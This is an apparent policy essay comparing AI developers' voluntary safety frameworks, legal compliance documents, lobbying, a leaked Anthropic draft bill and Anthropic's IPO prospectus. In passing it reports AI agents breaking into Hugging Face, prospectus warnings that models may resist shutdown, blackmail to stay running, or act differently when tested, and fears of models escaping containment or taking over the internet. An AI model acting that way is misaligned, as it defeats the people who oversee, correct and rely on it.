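| Severe harm | The most severe harms, with no figure | Legal definitions, such as SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyber offence; CBRN; AI sabotage and loss of control |
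| Models covered | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already reported on | Anthropic's frontier models |
| Who can change it | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | SB 53 leaves this to the company |
| Notice of changes | On or before the day the change takes effect | SB 53 allows up to 30 days after a material change, and requires a justification |

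Here too, the compliance framework covers risks missing from the voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for cyberattacks, which Anthropic lists first in its summary of the compliance framework. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, not expand it to cover every obligation. That is a reasonable way to organise the material, but someone who read only the better-known voluntary policy could easily conclude that Anthropic had no standing plan for models that can hack.

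The voluntary policy goes further on automated research. Once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, the kind its promises to delay also cover, it plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans unconventional research into defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Most laws don't require anything this specific. Anthropic treats many such goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, and says they are not hard commitments.

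Anthropic also gives earlier notice of changes to its voluntary policy than SB 53 requires for a compliance framework. OpenAI's voluntary policy sets no notice period. Anthropic chose to make this commitment strict, so the lack of legal force can't fully explain why a company leaves a commitment loose.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would make sure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its old commitment to pause. It made the change openly, but SB 53 didn't require it to, because the law's rules on changes apply to the framework a company publishes under it, and Anthropic had designated a different document for that purpose.

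### What the public version leaves out

Someone who reads both of a company's documents may still not see all of its policy. Under the EU Code, a company gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish a summary only so far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary at all if all its models qualify as similarly safe as, or safer than, models that have already been fully assessed.

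SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework itself. The company may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

OpenAI uses one 20-page document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in both California and the EU. It is the company's official framework in California and the public summary of a fuller "Safety & Security Framework" in the EU. With its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore has at least three standing safety documents, two of which are public.

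Readers can learn less from a summary than from a redacted text of the same length, because a redaction shows where something is missing. Suppose a company tests its models every time it doubles their computing power, but wants to keep this secret. Readers of a redacted framework would see a gap and a reason for it, but in a summary the company could write that it tests "at appropriate points", and readers wouldn't know that a precise rule existed.

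Some passages in OpenAI's text are vague. OpenAI says that it may conduct lighter tests "from time to time" at suitable trigger points, and that it may consult outside experts. In METR's far more specific example, an imaginary company tests a model at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, before new teams get access and before the model receives new tools. The public can't tell whether OpenAI's unpublished EU framework is as specific as METR's example or as vague as these passages, though the AI Office is in a position to know.

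Anthropic produces two versions of its Risk Reports for staff and a more heavily redacted one for the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, receive the full text. Anthropic has also published public versions of individual reports. In February 2026, it released what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage its work.

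Outside reviewers can receive a version of the report from which Anthropic has removed only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. They then publish their own assessment, including whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. That is a much better check than a promise to redact sparingly. But the review is required only when a report on a "highly capable" model leaves out so much that outsiders can't tell whether they agree with its conclusions, or when the trust asks for one.

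Between February and July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of staff entitled to the full text. But it also added a promise to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each. The new rule resembles SB 53's, although it applies to a voluntary report.

OpenAI's voluntary policy gives employees less information. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public gets the scope and results of the tests and OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property, and it doesn't promise to mark what it has removed.

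### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers had safety frameworks before the law required them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, arguing that the bill would formalise what many companies already did, and cited Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as itself. Meta had published a Frontier AI Framework by then, and OpenAI credits that framework with influencing the criteria for which risks to track. Elon Musk's xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025.

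Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A voluntary policy can therefore cover manipulation, and in leaving it out, OpenAI was choosing which harms to count as severe.

In the summer of 2025, Google agreed to sign the whole EU Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, but it hasn't accepted the Code's rule about publishing a summary. Large developers can't opt out of SB 53's requirements in this way.

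### One document or two?

The best argument for separate documents is that the same words can mean different things in safety research and in law. Suppose a company wrote in a single document that it had found "no catastrophic risk". That could be true if the company meant a threat to humanity's survival, but false if a regulator read it as a risk of 50 deaths. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. With two documents, safety staff can write about the disasters that worry them most, while lawyers use the statute's terms.

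Laws also rely on computing-power thresholds, which may miss a dangerous model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's voluntary policy has no such cut-off, so it would apply to a smaller model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. A company with only a compliance framework might have no written plan for that model.

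Companies also promise more when they can't be fined for falling short. OpenAI's promise to halt development, which critics might prefer to see in its compliance framework, may be an example. If OpenAI had been allowed only one document, it might well have dropped the promise, which it later acted on, at least in part.

But this argument can excuse any weak compliance framework, because a company can always say that its real ambitions are in the other document, which it can change when it likes. Outsiders also have to work out which document applies to which model, and whether one has been revised since the other. A company's practices can also change before either document does. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave another account of the company's safeguards, covering models from research through internal use to release.

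OpenAI has not fully separated its two frameworks either. It says that together they describe its practices, and the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary policy for details of who makes release decisions. A court might one day have to decide how much of the voluntary policy these references make enforceable. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex has already raised the question of when a company's own safety promises have legal consequences.

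Most of the differences between these documents are in scope, and the companies' explanations account for them reasonably well. But neither precision nor the need to use legal terms explains why OpenAI copied the threshold for Critical models into its compliance framework and left out the commitment to halt. A plausible reason is that OpenAI did not want a regulator to be able to enforce that commitment. OpenAI could answer this criticism by stating in the framework what it will do when a model reaches each tier, or by marking, as METR did, which passages the law requires and which are its own.

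## What companies tell the public about regulation and what they ask of lawmakers

Companies also try to shape the laws that their compliance frameworks have to satisfy. Enough of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying texts are public to compare what they asked of lawmakers with what they said in public. Both have asked for less regulation than their public statements suggest. But OpenAI made many of its conflicting statements years apart, and Anthropic has also lobbied in private for what it said in public, though this somewhat hurt its own interests.

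### Channels and disclosure rules

A company can write to officials, propose new wording for parts of a bill, or draft a whole bill and hope a legislator adopts it. It can also leave this work to a trade association. A member company can then stay silent about a bill, or even praise it, while the association it helps fund tries to stop it. Companies and their executives can also give money to political action committees, which spend it on elections. Super PACs, the committees with the most money, can accept unlimited donations as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates.

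US law requires companies to disclose more about their lobbying spending than about their positions. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies that lobby the federal government report every quarter roughly how much they spent, which subjects and bills they worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to say whether they wanted a bill to pass or what changes they proposed. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that total doesn't show whether its lobbyists asked for stricter or looser rules. The subjects a company lobbies on are a little more informative. In California, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres, so some of its lobbying has ordinary commercial aims.

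California's legislature also publishes bill analyses that list the organisations that have registered support or opposition, sometimes with a qualification such as "support if amended".

People can request documents from European Union institutions, including lobbyists' papers and officials' meeting notes. The process is slow, but it can reveal the exact wording a company proposed. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have used it to obtain a draft bill from a congressional office. This helps explain why OpenAI's European lobbying became public through a records request, while Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak.

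### OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the EU's draft AI Act. According to the official record, which TIME obtained (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*), they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk". That label brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

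In a seven-page follow-up paper in September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. It also wanted companies to be able to make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment.

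OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version of the Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and legislators had added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. Other companies had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI may not have been responsible for either change.

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its precautions, but would not accept those precautions as a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that the EU's AI Act had changed a great deal since then,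 and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The mismatch between OpenAI's paper and Altman's testimony is mostly one of scope. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, while the paper dealt with GPT-3 and everyday uses such as writing exam questions. The timing also helps explain the difference, since OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. Altman was also open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning. Still, someone who heard him call for regulation that spring could not have known that OpenAI's most detailed advice to European officials had been about narrowing the Act.

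Altman's later statements conflict more directly with his testimony. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down and face lawsuits over certain catastrophic harms. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. That fitted Altman's call for a federal agency, although Congress was not close to creating one. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed" system of prior government approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's wording invited that answer, but the licensing Altman had proposed less than two years earlier is a form of prior approval.

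OpenAI opposed SB 53 in the summer of 2025. In a public letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, it warned about the cost of complying with state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This was a poor argument against the law Newsom signed that September, because the law's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

By 2026, OpenAI was describing such laws as a foundation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2 June 2026) proposes that Congress copy the main state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Overriding state law in this way is called *preemption*, and OpenAI calls the whole sequence "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global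 affairs officer, praised all three states for moving the country towards a common baseline, though OpenAI had been fighting California's law less than a year earlier.

The June plan also shows how far OpenAI had moved from licensing. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate powerful models before release, but it could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in its clause-by-clause commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that Congress could preempt state laws immediately, before the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that the plan relies on exist, which might leave no working state or federal system for a time. The plan keeps companies liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, but OpenAI gives little detail on how that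 would work.

OpenAI disagreed with the White House, which had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Fortune). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

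OpenAI made this request a year after opposing SB 53, and after its own models broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in is a plausible reason for the change in position. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring and would benefit if its rivals had to pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that the rules could create a "moat" around established companies but might also be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same point about small companies in its 2025 letter to argue against regulation.

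Under both explanations, OpenAI would ask for monitoring rules once it had built the monitoring. The explanations differ in what they predict it would do about federal law. Under its June plan, Congress would eventually replace SB 53, so stricter requirements in California would not last long unless Congress adopted them too. If OpenAI wants the rules for safety reasons, it should press for them in the federal law as hard as it presses for preemption.

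### Google, Meta and political money

Google and Meta have mostly opposed strict rules openly, so their public statements and their lobbying differ less. On SB 1047, Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns". Google had also lobbied in Europe to put the AI Act's strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. Meta publicly refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, but it called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. Both companies supported preemption in 2025, as did OpenAI. Their consistency deserves only limited credit, because a company that never asks for strong regulation doesn't contradict itself by lobbying against it.

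Trade associations make positions harder to attribute to individual companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. So did Tech:NYC, which represents those three companies and Microsoft. An association's letter is weaker evidence of a member's position than the member's own letter, since members may disagree. But a member can disagree publicly, and if it stays silent, it benefits from the lobbying without having to defend it.

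The same difficulty arises with executives' political donations. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and not everything the committee does should be treated as company policy. But OpenAI praised the RAISE Act in July 2026, after its president had funded a campaign against the law's sponsor.

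Meta gave money directly, and started committees of its own in 2025. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, carried a report that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. The withdrawal doesn't show that Meta had changed its mind, since a company may also withdraw money because it expects to lose. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation cost Anthropic real money, and it fitted the company's public position better than the bill Anthropic circulated later that year.

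### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic has sometimes lobbied privately for what it says publicly. In May 2025, Congress was considering a large budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic urged members to vote against it. This angered White House officials when most technology companies were trying to please them. Anthropic took this position in private before it could get public credit for it, and Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* days later.

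Anthropic has been more guarded about state laws. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after legislators made many of them, wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Campus Technology's headline, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), is a fair description of the letter. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later but said it would prefer federal rules.

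On 10 June 2026, Anthropic published its own proposal for such rules, the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presented it as a plan to give governments legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The framework itself is more tentative, listing several ways to create that authority, which lawmakers could combine, and adding that they might start with a lighter approach (Anthropic, 2026). Its proposals on testing, disclosure and preemption are much firmer.

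On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The table compares it with the framework.

| Subject | Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | Leaked draft bill (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Options include missing reports, inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
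| Size of harm | Follows SB 53's definition | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who can block it | A government agency or, as one option, a court at the agency's request | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside evaluators | Independent of the developer; suggests standards, ratings and possibly licences | Register with Commerce and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
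| State laws | Preemption only in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and limits states' power to suspend models |

#### The power to block a model

The draft narrows the grounds for blocking a model more than the table can show. If a developer refused to give its evaluator enough access to examine a new model, one of the framework's options would let the agency bar the company from deploying more models until it provided that access. Under the draft, the government could stop the model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk, even though no outsider had properly examined it.

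The draft also makes less use of the evaluators' work. To limit the agency's discretion, Anthropic's framework suggests letting it act only on listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment. The draft nearly reverses this. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had found. The department would need the expertise that the outside evaluation was supposed to provide.

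Anthropic had already proposed court enforcement in June as a protection against overreach, so the court's role in the draft is not itself a divergence, but the instructions to the court are new. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be unlikely to overlook that harm, but the wording would help the developer's lawyers argue for a narrower order and give the government's lawyers no comparable help.

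#### The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

The framework and the draft both use the thresholds in California law. In SB 53, these help define the risks that a company has to plan for and describe, while the draft also uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. They may be far too high for that emergency power, even if they are reasonable for planning and disclosure.

Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face breach would not have met it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused that much harm. But the draft covers the risk of such harm, so a court could in principle act before anyone was hurt. The word "imminent" may be the more serious obstacle, because an evaluator might show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to show that anyone was about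 to try.

#### Evaluators

In the framework, Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and raised the idea of paying them from a common fund. The draft has none of these protections and, Hashim reports, would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

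Anthropic had identified the problem and several possible remedies, but it drafted a bill without them. In June, it had only suggested "exploring" licences. The bill would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but this helps only if they are willing to identify such a risk.

#### Preemption

The mismatch on preemption is the hardest to explain away. When Anthropic released the framework, it said Congress should not override state law without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft was weaker than the framework on evaluators and on blocking, but it still overrode state laws. Bores made this argument within days of the leak. The framework offers options, which leaves some room for argument about what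 its "strongest measures" are, but it is hard to find a reading on which the draft contains them.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in The Next Web article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone but would stop states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin believes this would take away powers that state courts already have and make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic answers that the draft preserves state common law on liability. That would let people sue after a disaster, but Calvin is worried about whether courts could prevent one.

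#### The critics and Anthropic's reply

On thezvi, Mowshowitz called it unacceptable for Anthropic to promote such a bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a comparable bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It too requires outside evaluation and overrides state laws on frontier AI, but it gives the government more power to make and enforce rules. Mowshowitz regarded the FRONTIER Act as a compromise from before a summer of serious AI incidents, and saw no reason for a safety-focused company to offer less in the autumn. He concluded that Anthropic feared government action against itself more than the government's inability to act against everyone.

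Bullock thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for going further than other leading AI companies had. He liked its provision for auditors to work with a company continuously and its better rules on their access to information, though he thought the access rules had constitutional problems. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and said new bills should be stronger. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it overrode too many state laws.

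Bullock also defended Anthropic, arguing that rulemaking and emergency powers are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The suspension began on 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework. Anthropic may have trusted the government less when it wrote the bill than when it wrote the framework.

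This is a good explanation for the demanding court process and perhaps for the lack of rulemaking, but not for the limits on the states. A company that distrusts the White House has a reason to want other authorities to keep their powers, and the states hadn't suspended any of its models.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said policymakers had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the company had shared a version in bill form with a small number of offices. That version did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said a revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the harm threshold and propose requirements for evaluators.

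Cimino defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, though the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used it. He compared the process to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

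Cimino also pointed to changes that made the draft stricter. A court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that escaped containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement. These changes count against the idea that Anthropic systematically removed whatever it found inconvenient, although the weaker clauses on blocking and preemption matter more.

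Some critics wanted a stronger bill, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, complained that the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The framework exempts companies that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on AI research. If the bill kept those limits, it would cover few start-ups.

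Anthropic's draft also looks better than OpenAI's blueprint because it would let a court stop a dangerous model, while the federal evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not stop one. Yet Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, gave a "glass half full" reading of OpenAI's warning about AI speeding up its own development. Because Anthropic has promised more, the same clause can diverge further from Anthropic's promises than from OpenAI's, even when Anthropic's policy is stronger.

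### Is a negotiating text a real position?

Anthropic described the draft in two different ways within days. On 16 October, a spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Cimino then described it as language for discussion. Critics were entitled to treat every clause as something Anthropic wanted if the spokesperson was right, but only as a place where Anthropic was willing to start the discussion if Cimino was.

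Legislation requires compromise, and Cimino noted that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves state regulation untouched. A company that refused to discuss preemption might have no influence on the result. But negotiators who want a strong law don't usually start by proposing a weak one. On an illustrative scale of strictness, existing law is at 3, the draft is at 5 and Anthropic's framework is at 8. If Anthropic wanted 8, it could have proposed 8 and settled for 6. By proposing 5, it signaled that it would accept 5, and the final law might well be weaker still. Proposing 5 makes sense if Anthropic thought nobody would read a proposal at 8, or if it wanted 5.

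Anthropic's draft would have been difficult to strengthen later, which weakens the case for accepting a weak law as a first step. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or decided what counted as a safe model, and the states would have lost much of their power to act. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter, and it had not yet passed any federal AI law.

Private circulation has a reasonable purpose, because legislators may not want to discuss half-finished wording in public. It probably didn't mislead the congressional offices, which could compare the draft with the published framework. The public had only the framework, and some of Anthropic's staff may have had only that too. Mowshowitz says he rushed out his first post partly so that employees could look into the bill and ask questions.

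The draft is therefore good evidence of terms Anthropic was prepared to accept in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence of what it would have written on its own. Its response to stricter bills should help show whether it preferred the draft's terms or only accepted them. If Anthropic supports a bill that gives the government more power to block models, the draft was probably a compromise. If it lobbies to weaken such a bill to match the draft, the draft's terms were the ones it wanted.

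## What investors are told about safety

People who buy shares relying on a false prospectus can sue for their losses, so a company can't dismiss a prospectus as a starting point for discussion, as Anthropic could when its draft bill leaked. Anthropic's statements about safety in its October 2026 filing therefore carry more legal risk than anything in its voluntary policy, and its lawyers had good reason to write them differently.

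### How a prospectus gets written

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus. It can't sell any shares until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, so the regulator could raise questions before the public saw it. It published the filing on 26 October and then amended it. On 18 November, the day the statement took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares.

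Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement, on the day it took effect, contained a false claim about a material fact or misled readers by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, so their lawyers question each claim before it goes in. The company doesn't have that defence. Damages can't exceed the offering price, which for Anthropic comes to about $81 billion.

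An essay on the chief executive's website carries much less legal risk. Investors might sue under the general ban on securities fraud if the essay were false, but they would have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about the truth.

A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, the US Supreme Court said in 1988 that courts should weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. A company worth $1 trillion with a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $10 billion. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had to treat human extinction as a disclosure question even if they thought it very unlikely. But the test only measures importance to investors.

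Courts usually don't hold companies liable for vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer Cigna's general statements about integrity and compliance. Courts would probably treat Anthropic's stated belief that the market will reward trustworthy AI the same way. A claim that it tests every model for a month before release would not count as puffery, because anyone with the records could check it. A lawyer who wants to mention safety without creating a liability will therefore choose vague wording.

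A 1995 law protects established public companies from liability to investors over forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew they were false. Congress excluded first share offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on this law for what it told investors about future models in its offering. Judges may still apply an older, less certain rule that a specific warning can offset an optimistic forecast, which gives lawyers another reason to attach warnings to every plan. Anthropic will have the 1995 protection for its annual reports, where it could say more about what it would do with a dangerous model at less legal risk.

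A risk warning doesn't protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic was more careful. According to NDTV Profit, its filing describes a 2025 case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets.

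In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, the securities-law expert John Coffee says that warning investors about risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, but its liability for harm done by its products is a separate matter.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's risk factors take up 28% of its filing. In a September draft of the prospectus, Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business. The risk factors of SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June 2026, take up about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%. The two companies follow the same rules and both build frontier models, so the law alone doesn't explain the difference. But many of Anthropic's pages are about ordinary problems, such as the supply of chips from Taiwan, and page counts are a poor measure of how candid a company is about catastrophic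 risks.

Anthropic says that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports further warnings that AI could evolve beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

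In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that models may know when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that people might not discover these until a released model had caused a serious incident. The warning about testing agrees with Anthropic's public 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. The warning is harder to reconcile with the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic plans to make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk, because those arguments depend partly on such tests. The difference is that investors got a blunter account of how the tests might fail.

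Investors also read about harms that the voluntary policy leaves out. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's admission that its products' effects on mental health and cognitive development are "not yet fully understood", and its warning that children may be especially vulnerable. Anthropic wrote the policy to address catastrophes, so the difference here is only in scope.

Anthropic defended its draft bill by saying that people could still sue under state common law. According to CBS News, it also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Both statements can be true, but the second is a reason to have less confidence in lawsuits as a substitute for stopping the model.

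### Amodei's call to slow down

Six weeks before the public filing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what more capable misaligned models might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such models could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

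He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that this might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

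In September, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, goes no further. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he expected a company that slowed down alone to lose some of that advantage. Anyone who read only the headlines would have expected more from Anthropic, because Amodei was describing what the whole industry should do, while the prospectus is about one company.

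The essay is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's steady release of new models. The company told investors in the September draft that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

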